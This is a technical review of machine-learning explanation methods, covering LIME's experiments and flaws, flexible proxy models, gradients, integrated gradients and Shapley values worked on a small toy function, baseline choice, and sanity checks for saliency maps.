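In the paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

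Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier labelled eight correctly, but it labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a cue the classifier may be using.

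| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably did help the students notice the snow, since 13 more of them mentioned it. But the students never saw a good classifier, so the number who trusted the bad one might have fallen from 10 to 3 because LIME's pictures make people distrust any classifier. The flaw was also simple, visible and known to the researchers, so the result doesn't show how often LIME would reveal a flaw that nobody had planted. The experiment also had no group that looked at the ten photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look, particularly since 12 students had suspected snow from the start.

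Ribeiro and colleagues did not compare LIME with any salience map either. An occlusion map might have revealed the snow just as well. LIME's explanations of photographs in the paper show the important superpixels and grey out the rest, which makes them salience maps by the usual definition. The students didn't need the proxy's weights or predictions to notice that the visible patches were snow. So the wolf study supports the importance promise but provides little evidence about the supposed advantage of linear proxies.

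### Why the same prediction can get different explanations

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a second run on the same input can return different weights and even different features. *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies this sampling as the main source of instability and notes that practitioners are often unaware of it. Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because of the kernel. But according to *GLIME* (2023), a narrow kernel makes the instability worse, because most copies get so little weight that the fit depends on very few of them and stabilizes slowly as LIME draws more.

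The default kernel width for images, 0.25, can mean an extremely narrow neighbourhood or a fairly broad one, depending on how distance is measured. If D is the straight-line distance between lists of ones and zeros, greying out a single superpixel gives D = 1 and a weight of e^(−16), about one nine-millionth. However, the reference manual of the Python package lime gives cosine distance as the default for images, which depends on the share of superpixels that are missing. With half of them missing, the distance is 0.29, and the same formula gives a weight of about 0.25.

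For tables of data, the default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With 13 columns it is 2.7, on a scale where 1 is a typical spread of a column's values. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, object that the default width "cannot be regarded as truly local". The package also draws numerical values around the average of the training data, unless the user changes a setting to draw them around the person whose prediction needs explaining. Under the default, many of the copies for an unusual loan applicant will look more like an average applicant.

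No formula determines which copies should count most. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that on/off features have far too many combinations for a linear model to match. Ten superpixels have 1,024 combinations, but a weighted sum with a constant has only 11 numbers to adjust, so someone has to decide which combinations the sum should match most closely. Kernel SHAP, covered in the next section, fits the same kind of sum but weights the copies differently, and Mittelstadt and colleagues see no reason to prefer either rule in advance.

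### Copies unlike real data, and causes without a patch

The altered copies can also be unrealistic. LIME's usual sampling ignores dependencies between features, as *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes, so it may produce a record of a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Photographs with greyed-out patches have the same problem, as do the blanked-out images in masking tests. The proxy may then accurately describe how the model treats inputs it will never receive.

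The explanation also depends on what replaces a missing piece, as with any baseline. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that if the replacement is a blurred version of the photograph, only fine texture seems to matter, because blurring keeps the colours. A loan applicant's salary can't be removed, so LIME has to compare it with another salary, and there is no obvious choice.

Some causes of a prediction don't correspond to any particular superpixel. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of present and absent superpixels can express the tone of the whole picture. The fidelity score can be high despite this problem. If the model's score for "retro" falls steadily as more patches turn grey, a weighted sum fits it well, and the resulting explanation is that every patch matters a little.

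### Whether users see the fidelity score

The Python package only partly follows the 2016 proposal to show users how faithful each explanation is. The function that fits the proxy returns its R². The manual describes display functions that can show the weights, the class probabilities and the predicted value, but it lists no option for showing R². Users can retrieve the score with one line of code, but those who don't know about it will probably never see it.

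For photographs, the package by default allows up to 100,000 superpixels in the fit, which in practice means all of them, but the picture highlights only the five with the largest positive weights. The R² measures how well the full proxy fits, but the five highlighted patches have no score of their own, and a user can't recover the full proxy from them.

The R version of LIME does better. According to its change log, all plots now show the fit so that users can assess the explanation. The documentation for ELI5, another Python package with its own version of LIME, goes further. It warns users not to trust an explanation when the proxy's score is low, and adds that a high score may only mean that the generated copies were too easy. For example, if nearly every altered review still gets "negative", a proxy that always answers "negative" will agree with the model almost every time.

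### "Explanations must be wrong"

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no score can make this kind of explanation reliable. If a proxy matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original, so "explanations must be wrong" somewhere. A proxy that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who receives one explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

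Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that simplified models are wrong but compare them with models in science. Newton's physics fails at very large and very small scales when high precision matters, but engineers still use it because they know where it works. Similarly, people can use a proxy to answer "what if" questions reliably inside its domain, provided they know the domain and the size of the error. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that researchers rarely test or document these limits. They also doubt that such proxies help the people a decision affects.

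This is a good reply to the 90% argument. An applicant learns almost nothing about her own case from 90% agreement over all inputs. She could use the fact that the error is typically 0.02 on copies of her application with one or two changes, if the copies are realistic and the software reports both the error and the kind of copies it was measured on. Users often get neither, as the previous subsection describes.

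Rudin also objects that a proxy can imitate a model with little error while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history in the data. If so, the linear model could predict the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS computes them.

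LIME's unrealistic copies give it some protection against this mistake. When LIME changes race independently of age and criminal history, the score from a model that ignores race doesn't change, so race gets a weight near zero. Sampling that respects the real correlations would make the copies more realistic but bring the problem back. Someone who wants to know which features a program uses may therefore prefer unrealistic copies, while someone who wants forecasts for real people may prefer realistic ones.

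Rudin's solution is to avoid the black box. A model with three short rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Where such a model exists, there is little reason to use a proxy for a secret one. Ribeiro and colleagues were thinking of other tasks, and argue that a readable model with five or ten features isn't suitable for text. Rudin agrees that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, but she is dissatisfied with salience maps there too. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog, so they show which part of the image the network uses but not how it uses it.

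### Proxies that bend

A straight proxy can't follow a curved score, so several researchers have tried more flexible ones. Shrestha and colleagues build theirs from hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a threshold and rise in a straight line on the other. A sum of hinges can have a different slope in each region, so it can give income a large effect up to some level and almost none above it. Shrestha and colleagues also draw the copies from a ball around the input, whereas LIME draws them widely and then gives distant ones less weight.

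They measured the typical error on 50,000 fresh copies, so that no proxy was scored on the data used to fit it. Averaged over five data sets and several kernel widths, the error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that samples from the same kind of ball but keeps a linear proxy, had already reduced LIME's error by 47.0%. So most of the improvement came from choosing nearby copies, and the hinges added the rest.

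The results for a neural network that classifies wines show how much depends on the width. The errors are in units of probability.

| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON (linear, nearby copies) | Hinge functions, nearby copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |

Close to the input, a linear proxy fitted to well-chosen altered copies of that input is as good as a nonlinear one. At LIME's default kernel width, its typical error is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far too large for predicting the network's output.

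Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replace the linear model with a decision tree whose yes-or-no tests become gradual transitions, so that training can adjust all of them together. They explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight sets of tabular data. The R² of the linear proxy ranged from 0.24 on handwritten digits to 0.89 on diabetes records. The new tree raised it from 0.30 to 0.96 on Californian house prices, but on house prices from Ames, Iowa, the tree scored 0.71 and the linear proxy 0.87. A more flexible proxy has more parameters to fit using the same copies, and it doesn't always fit them well.

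The trees also gave less consistent explanations. On the digits, the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs was 0.82 for the trees and 0.98 for the linear proxy, where 1 means that the weights always keep the same proportions. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute the variation to the tree's greater expressive power. That may be right, but a user who gets two different explanations of one digit still has to decide which to believe. The linear proxy's consistency is little reason to trust it, since its R² on those digits was only 0.24.

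More flexible proxies are also harder to summarise. Shrestha and colleagues add up the coefficients of all the hinges that involve a feature to get one attribution for it. The resulting list is easy to read, but it leaves out the thresholds that made the proxy accurate, so a reader can't reproduce the proxy's predictions from the list alone.

*ABLE* keeps the linear model but changes where it is fitted. If an applicant is far from the border between "approve" and "refuse", nearly all her altered copies get the same answer, so LIME's explanation reveals little about what would change that answer. ABLE starts from copies near the applicant and searches for the smallest changes that flip the model's answer, then for small changes that flip it back. This gives pairs of points on either side of the border. A linear model fitted to these pairs had the highest fidelity in 16 of 18 comparisons with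 LIME and three of its variants. The explanation describes the nearest part of the border, which helps someone who wants a different decision, but it may not describe how the score changes right around the applicant's current situation.

### A close match that misses what makes the network accurate

Even a high fidelity score only measures how closely the proxy matches the network. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, asked whether a proxy that imitates a network well also captures what makes the network better than a simpler model. He trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, a linear proxy to imitate the network, and an ordinary linear model to predict the costs directly. The proxies in this study cover the whole data set, unlike LIME's, which each cover one neighbourhood.

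| Model | R² with the network's predictions | R² with actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on actual costs | not reported | 0.78 |
| Linear proxy trained on the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The proxy reproduces 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, but it predicts costs less accurately than a linear model built without the network. The proxy missed the nonlinear patterns the network had learned, which made up a small part of its output but were important to its accuracy. The proxy's weights therefore don't explain why the network beats simpler models.

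Eshbaugh found a related problem with Californian house prices. He trained a network and its proxy on areas in the middle 80% of incomes, then tested them on the richest and poorest tenths as well. The proxy's R² with the network was about 0.65 in both the middle group and the richest areas. The proxy's price predictions were clearly worse than the network's in the middle group but better in the richest areas, because the network had become unreliable there. This change could not be detected from the fidelity score, only by comparing the predictions with actual prices.

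## One small function explained by five methods

When two explanations of a real network disagree, one may be wrong, or they may be answering different questions. It is easier to tell which with a function simple enough to explain by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂).

This function is a small version of the photograph with two cats from the first section. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are how much of each cat is visible, from 0 to 1, and the score is their sum, capped at 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), with both cats fully visible, and the baseline is (0, 0), with neither visible. The score is 0 with no cats and 1 with either cat or both.

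A network with a single ReLU can compute this function. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses it to illustrate saturation, in which a score levels off. Large networks saturate too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) tested Inception, the image classifier from the previous section, on photographs brightened gradually from black to normal. For most photographs, the score had levelled off by about a fifth of normal brightness.

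### The gradient and occlusion both give zero

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well past the point where the score stops rising. Changing either input by 0.01 leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is (0, 0). Occlusion compares f(1, 1) with f(0, 1) and f(1, 0). All three are 1, so it also gives (0, 0).

Shrikumar and colleagues count both results as failures because the inputs clearly affect the score. But the zero gradient is correct for small changes, and here even for fairly large ones, since both inputs can fall to 0.5 together without changing the score. Occlusion's zeros are also correct, because hiding either cat alone changes nothing. It would be wrong to conclude that hiding both also changes nothing, because that would lower the score from 1 to 0.

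The gradient and occlusion explanations correspond to the same linear proxy, which predicts a score of 1 for every input. The gradient's proxy is the first-order Taylor expansion at (1, 1). *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that occlusion's attributions are the weights of a linear model fitted only to the complete input and the copies with one feature missing.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids the flat region by starting from the baseline. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has moved:

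IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the two cats fade in together, and the score at each point is min(1, 2α). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that. The average is ½ and each input moves a distance of 1, so the attributions are (½, ½).

Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a number of steps. With five steps, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, only the first two fall on the slope, and each cat gets 0.4. The total is then 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps, it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the total with its correct value, and find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring it within 5%.

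They defend the method with axioms, which are properties they think every attribution method should have:

- *Sensitivity.* If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. A feature that the function doesn't use gets zero.
- *Implementation invariance.* Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however engineers built them.
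- *Linearity.* If a network's score is a weighted sum of two other networks' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- *The sum property.* The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- *Symmetry.* Two features that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal attributions.

The gradient violates sensitivity because it is zero at (2, 0), even though moving there from (0, 0) changes only x₁ and raises the score from 0 to 1. Layer-wise relevance propagation violates implementation invariance because its result can depend on how the layers are arranged.

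The first four axioms still allow many answers. Suppose the route reveals the first cat completely and then the second. The output rises only while the first cat appears, so the attributions are (1, 0). The opposite order gives (0, 1). Both routes satisfy these axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that also always satisfies symmetry.

### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

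Averaging over several routes can also satisfy symmetry, and the best-known method of this kind is the Shapley value. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of joint work among the players. The players join one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for the increase when they join, averaged over all possible orders. To explain a model, let v(S) be the score when the features in the set S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

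φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S join before i. With two cats there are two orders. The cat that joins first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each cat is first half the time, so the Shapley values are (½, ½).

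This agreement with integrated gradients is partly luck. Integrated gradients uses inputs in which both cats are partly visible, while the Shapley value uses only inputs in which each cat is fully present or absent. The two methods disagree on min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives (1, 0) because x₁ is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline. The Shapley values are (½, ½) because raising either input alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

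Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected Shapley values to linear proxies. Their Kernel SHAP method fits a weighted sum, g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d, to on/off copies of the input, as LIME does. But a copy with k of the d features present gets the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of copies with exactly k features present. If the fit includes every copy, its weights φ₁ to φ_d are exactly the Shapley values. With ten features, a copy with one feature present or one missing has a weight of 0.1, and a copy with five present has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's kernel favours only copies close to the original, whereas this one favours nearly empty copies just as much.

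The formula divides by zero when all features are present or all are absent. Those two copies get infinite weight, so the proxy has to match the model exactly on both. For the two cats, this means φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. The other two copies each have weight ½, so the fit minimises ½(1 − φ₁)² + ½(1 − φ₂)². Substituting φ₂ = 1 − φ₁ gives a minimum at φ₁ = ½, so the proxy is ½x₁ + ½x₂.

Exact Shapley values need 2ᵈ copies, so practical versions use a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee report that Kernel SHAP reaches similar accuracy to sampling random orders with fewer runs of the model.

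They also argued that Shapley values are the only additive attributions of this kind with three properties: the sum property, zero for features missing from the original input, and consistency. Consistency means that a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every combination as before. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that these properties don't single out Shapley values. A method that always adds x₁ before x₂ has all three but gives the two cats (1, 0). *Mathematically Rigorous Proofs for Shapley Explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a full proof that the attributions are unique once symmetry is added as a fourth requirement.

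### A linear fit that counts every copy equally

The fifth explanation is an ordinary linear fit to the four on/off copies, all with the same weight. This is LIME with an unlimited kernel, as in the "not good" example in the previous section. The average score is 1 with the first cat and ½ without it, so its weight is ½, and the second cat's weight is the same. The average over all four copies is 0.75, which makes the intercept 0.25:

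g(x₁, x₂) = 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The table compares the three proxies on the four copies.

| Copy | Actual score | Gradient and occlusion: always 1 | Shapley: ½x₁ + ½x₂ | Equal weights: 0.25 + ½x₁ + ½x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cats (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| First cat (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second cat (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| No cats (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Exact predictions | | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
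| R², counting copies equally | | −1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The equally weighted proxy is off by 0.25 on every copy, so its squared errors add up to 0.25. The actual scores differ from their average by squared amounts that add up to 0.75, so R² is 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 2/3. No linear proxy has a higher R² on these copies. However, this one predicts 1.25 for the input being explained, even though f can never exceed 1.

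R² ranks the proxies in the opposite order from the number of exact predictions. The proxy that always answers 1 is right on three of the four inputs, but its one large error gives it a lower R² than a proxy that always predicts the average. The Shapley proxy is exact when there are no cats or two cats, and wrong by ½ when there is one.

The Shapley and equally weighted proxies have the same weights only because there are two features. Game theorists call the weights of the equally weighted fit Banzhaf values, and *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) credits the connection to Hammer and Holzman. If there are three cats and any one of them is enough for a score of 1, each cat has a Shapley value of ⅓ and a Banzhaf value of ¼. The Banzhaf values add up to only ¾, so the equally weighted fit doesn't generally have the sum property.

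### Which question each answer gets right

Each explanation correctly answers at least one question about the two cats, and each one misleads a reader who uses it to answer another.

| Explanation | Attributions | Question it answers correctly | Question it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | What does a small change do? Nothing. | What does removing both do? It predicts no drop, but the score drops by 1. |
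| Occlusion | (0, 0) | What does removing one input do? Nothing. | What does removing both do? The two zeros add up to no drop. |
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½) | What does removing both do? The score drops by 1. | What does a small change do? It suggests a slope of ½, but the slope is 0. |
| Shapley values, Kernel SHAP | (½, ½) | What does removing both do? The score drops by 1. | What does removing one do? It predicts a drop of ½, but nothing happens. |
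| Equally weighted fit | (½, ½) | How much higher is the average score with an input than without it? By ½. | What is the score at (1, 1)? It predicts 1.25. |

No method can fix this using only two numbers. Both attributions must be 0 to predict the effect of removing either cat alone, but they must add up to 1 to predict the effect of removing both.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) bases a test called Sensitivity-n on this conflict. A method passes for a given n if, for every set of n features, their attributions add up to the drop in score when those features are removed. Occlusion always passes for n = 1, and the sum property is the case where n is the total number of features. The paper proves that none of five methods, including occlusion and integrated gradients, passes for every n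 unless the model behaves linearly.

Ancona and colleagues then measured how close the methods came to passing the test on real networks. For each of a thousand inputs per data set, they removed 100 random sets of features of each size and correlated the actual changes in score with the changes each method predicted. Occlusion was best for very small sets, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. They recommend integrated gradients, among others, for capturing the joint effect of many features. On a shallow network that rated film reviews, all the methods gave nearly the same answers because each word contributed almost independently of the others. So the choice of method matters most when features interact, and it should depend on how many features the user is considering changing.

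### What the sum property guarantees

The sum property requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. If the two scores differ, at least one feature must get a nonzero attribution, so a method with this property can't return (0, 0) for the two cats with a baseline of (0, 0). The property also puts the attributions in the same units as the score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes it as giving meaning to their size and sign. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it especially useful when the score's numerical value matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums.

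But many lists have the right total, including (½, ½), (1, 0) and (100, −99). The property also doesn't cover removing only some of the features. A later section covers theorems on how little a reader can infer from methods that have this property.

### A different baseline gives a different answer

Suppose the baseline is (½, 0), with the first cat half visible. The score there is already ½, so only ½ is left to divide. Along the straight line to the input, x₁ + x₂ rises from ½ to 2 and passes 1 when α = ⅓. The first input moves a distance of ½, so integrated gradients gives it ½ × ⅓ = 1/6. The second moves a distance of 1 and gets ⅓. For the Shapley value, whichever input changes first raises the score from ½ to 1, so each gets ¼. The two methods agreed under the first baseline but disagree under this one, even though the function and input are the same.

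| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Total to divide | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| (½, 0) | ½ | ½ | (1/6, ⅓) | (¼, ¼) |
| (½, ½) | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

With the last baseline, both methods give the same zeros as the gradient, and the sum property still holds. All of these results are calculated correctly, and each measures how the score differs from its value at one of three baselines.

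A user can choose the baseline to suit the question. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that the baseline for a refused loan applicant should match her on anything she can't change, such as her age. Those features then get zero, and the explanation covers only what she could do differently. When there is no obvious baseline, some methods average over many. *FRInGe* (2026) describes one, Expected Gradients, which draws baselines from the data. Averaging removes the dependence on one arbitrary choice, but it can give an answer that is right for none of the baselines. If (0, 0) and (½, ½) are equally likely, the average for the two cats is (¼, ¼).

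Lundberg and Lee instead handle missing features by averaging the score over the values those features tend to have when the others are as observed. This can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose two cats are either both present or both absent, with equal probability, and a model looks only at the second. Knowing that either cat is present raises the expected score from ½ to 1, so the Shapley values are (¼, ¼). Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten features, but this version of the Shapley value gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. The version with a fixed baseline gave them zero.

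Faithfulness tests may not settle which baseline to use. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) compared two baselines on two physics problems and found little difference in measured faithfulness, although it warns that maps from different baselines need not be correlated. The tests also use a baseline, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, even for a linear model, changing the test's baseline can change which attribution method scores best. *OperatorSHAP* recommends reporting the baseline with every attribution.

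### What a heatmap of (½, ½) hides

A heatmap of (½, ½) shows two equally bright patches. It doesn't show which of the three methods produced it, which baseline that method used, or whether the numbers measure the effect of removing one input or both. Very different functions can also produce the same heatmap. Sarpong and Commey work through x₁ × x₂, which needs both inputs, and get (½, ½) at (1, 1) from both integrated gradients and Shapley values. The average (x₁ + x₂)/2 gives the same result.

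| Function | Integrated gradients, Shapley values and equal fit | Drop when one input is removed | Intercept of the equally weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂): either input is enough | (½, ½) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2: each adds half | (½, ½) | ½ | 0 |
| x₁ × x₂: both are necessary | (½, ½) | 1 | −0.25 |

This map doesn't show whether covering one cat would change the network's score, which could stay the same, fall by half or fall to zero. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) similarly concludes that Shapley values fit intuition when a model adds up separate effects but are limited when it doesn't.

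The equally weighted proxy contains the missing information, since its intercept differs for each of the three functions, but a heatmap cannot show an intercept. An occlusion map would give each input a value of 0, ½ and 1 for the three functions respectively, matching the drop in the table. But if the software stretches every map to full brightness, the maps for ½ and 1 will look the same.

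## Salience maps tested on networks with random weights

The functions in the previous section were small enough that anyone could work out what each explanation should show. Nobody knows the correct salience map for a large image classifier, but an engineer can erase what the classifier has learned and check whether the map changes. If the map looks the same, it didn't depend on what the classifier had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

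### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down to the input. After each step, the researchers recompute the map for the same image and compare it with the original map. In a variant, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the rest trained, to find out which layers the map depends on.

In the second test, the researchers shuffle the training labels, so that a handwritten 3 may be labelled "7", and train a new network until it gets more than 95% of these labels right. It can only do this by memorising them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The researchers then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If an explanation of CT scans stayed the same after the diagnoses were shuffled, it could not have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

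For the first test, Adebayo and colleagues used a version of Inception trained on the photographs of ImageNet. They also trained a small convolutional network and a plain fully connected one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The label test used only these two smaller collections. The researchers measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

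- *Signed rank correlation* orders the pixels of each map by value. It is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated.
- *Absolute rank correlation* does the same after removing the minus signs.
- *SSIM*, the structural similarity index, compares the average, spread and pattern of values in small patches.
- *HOG similarity* compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

To check the scale, they compared real maps with pure noise. The similarity was close to zero on all four measures.

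### Which maps changed

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes | The map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | The map barely changes | The map changes, but still marks most of the digit as positive |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The outline of the object remains, but the signs change | The outline of the digit remains, but the signs change |

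Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also barely changed when the network's weights were randomized. In the clearest example, a network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the hand bones. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of the same network with completely random weights.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input were mixed. On Inception, a bird was still recognisable in the maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the absolute rank correlation stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, a change that someone looking at the maps might not have noticed.

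Adebayo and colleagues conclude that gradients and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail. However, in their SSIM results for Inception, Grad-CAM is in the same high cluster as the two methods that failed, so whether it passes depends on which measure of similarity one trusts.

### Why a random network can outline a bird

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network and no training data, so it would fail both tests completely. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembles some salience maps, especially those of guided backpropagation. When they blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the result also resembled the guided backpropagation map. A person who sees the outline of a bird next to the answer "bird" may think the outline explains the answer, although the same outline would appear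 next to any answer.

They also explained why a convolutional network can produce edges without any training. Such a network applies the same small filter at every position. Suppose a row of six pixels has brightness 1, 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, and the filter has the arbitrary weights 0.5 and −0.8. For each pair of neighbours, the filter computes 0.5 × left − 0.8 × right, a ReLU sets negative results to zero, and the network sums the results. The filter gives −0.3 inside the bright half and −0.06 inside the dark half, so both become zero. Only the pair at the border gives a positive number, 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34. The gradient of the sum is therefore (0, 0, 0.5, −0.8, 0, 0), which is nonzero only at the two pixels on either side of the edge. In general, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active, and that pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but different at an edge.

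Multiplying by the input is a second source of outlines in integrated gradients and gradient times input. Here is an invented row of pixels with a bright stroke on a black background.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
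| Gradient × input, trained | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Gradient × input, random | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.56 | 0 |

The two gradients are unrelated, but both products show the stroke. If the software drops the minus signs, the two pictures look much alike.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) measured this effect in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a reply to an early version of the experiments. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels always get an attribution of zero. The shared zeros alone produce a high absolute rank correlation. In a simulation with two unrelated lists of positive numbers, setting the same half of the entries to zero in both lists raised the correlation above 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomised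 networks fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. Multiplying an image separately by two random lists of numbers gives two results with a correlation of 0.42, so the brightness of the digit accounts for essentially all the remaining similarity.

Sundararajan and Taly also point out that the random network's attributions add up to almost zero, as the sum property requires when the score has fallen to near zero. This isn't visible in the pictures because the software rescales each one to full brightness. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling loses the sum, but argue that this doesn't affect how people see the picture. The signed numbers do change with the network, but the pictures people usually look at mostly don't. Sundararajan and Taly agree that better displays are needed, and suggest showing positive and negative attributions separately.

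In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues removed the input multiplier from integrated gradients. For Inception with randomised weights, the SSIM fell to almost half. They then ran the weights test on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The attributions changed as soon as randomisation began, with or without the multiplier. BERT represents each word by a long list of numbers, and the word's attribution is the sum over that list, so the multipliers tend to cancel out. Outlines that survive randomisation are therefore mainly a problem with images.

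### What failing and passing establish

A map that stays the same when the weights become random can't support claims about what the network learned. A doctor who saw only the guided backpropagation map of the hand X-ray couldn't tell whether the network had ever been trained. The map may still be useful for other purposes, such as outlining bones. It may also reflect the network's architecture, which randomising the weights doesn't change.

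A map that fails this test can still be accurate about the random network. In the six-pixel example, the gradient is exactly right because the random network responds only to the edge. If a trained network also relies on edges, accurate maps of both networks will look alike. A reader of such a map learns something true about the trained network, but not what training contributed.

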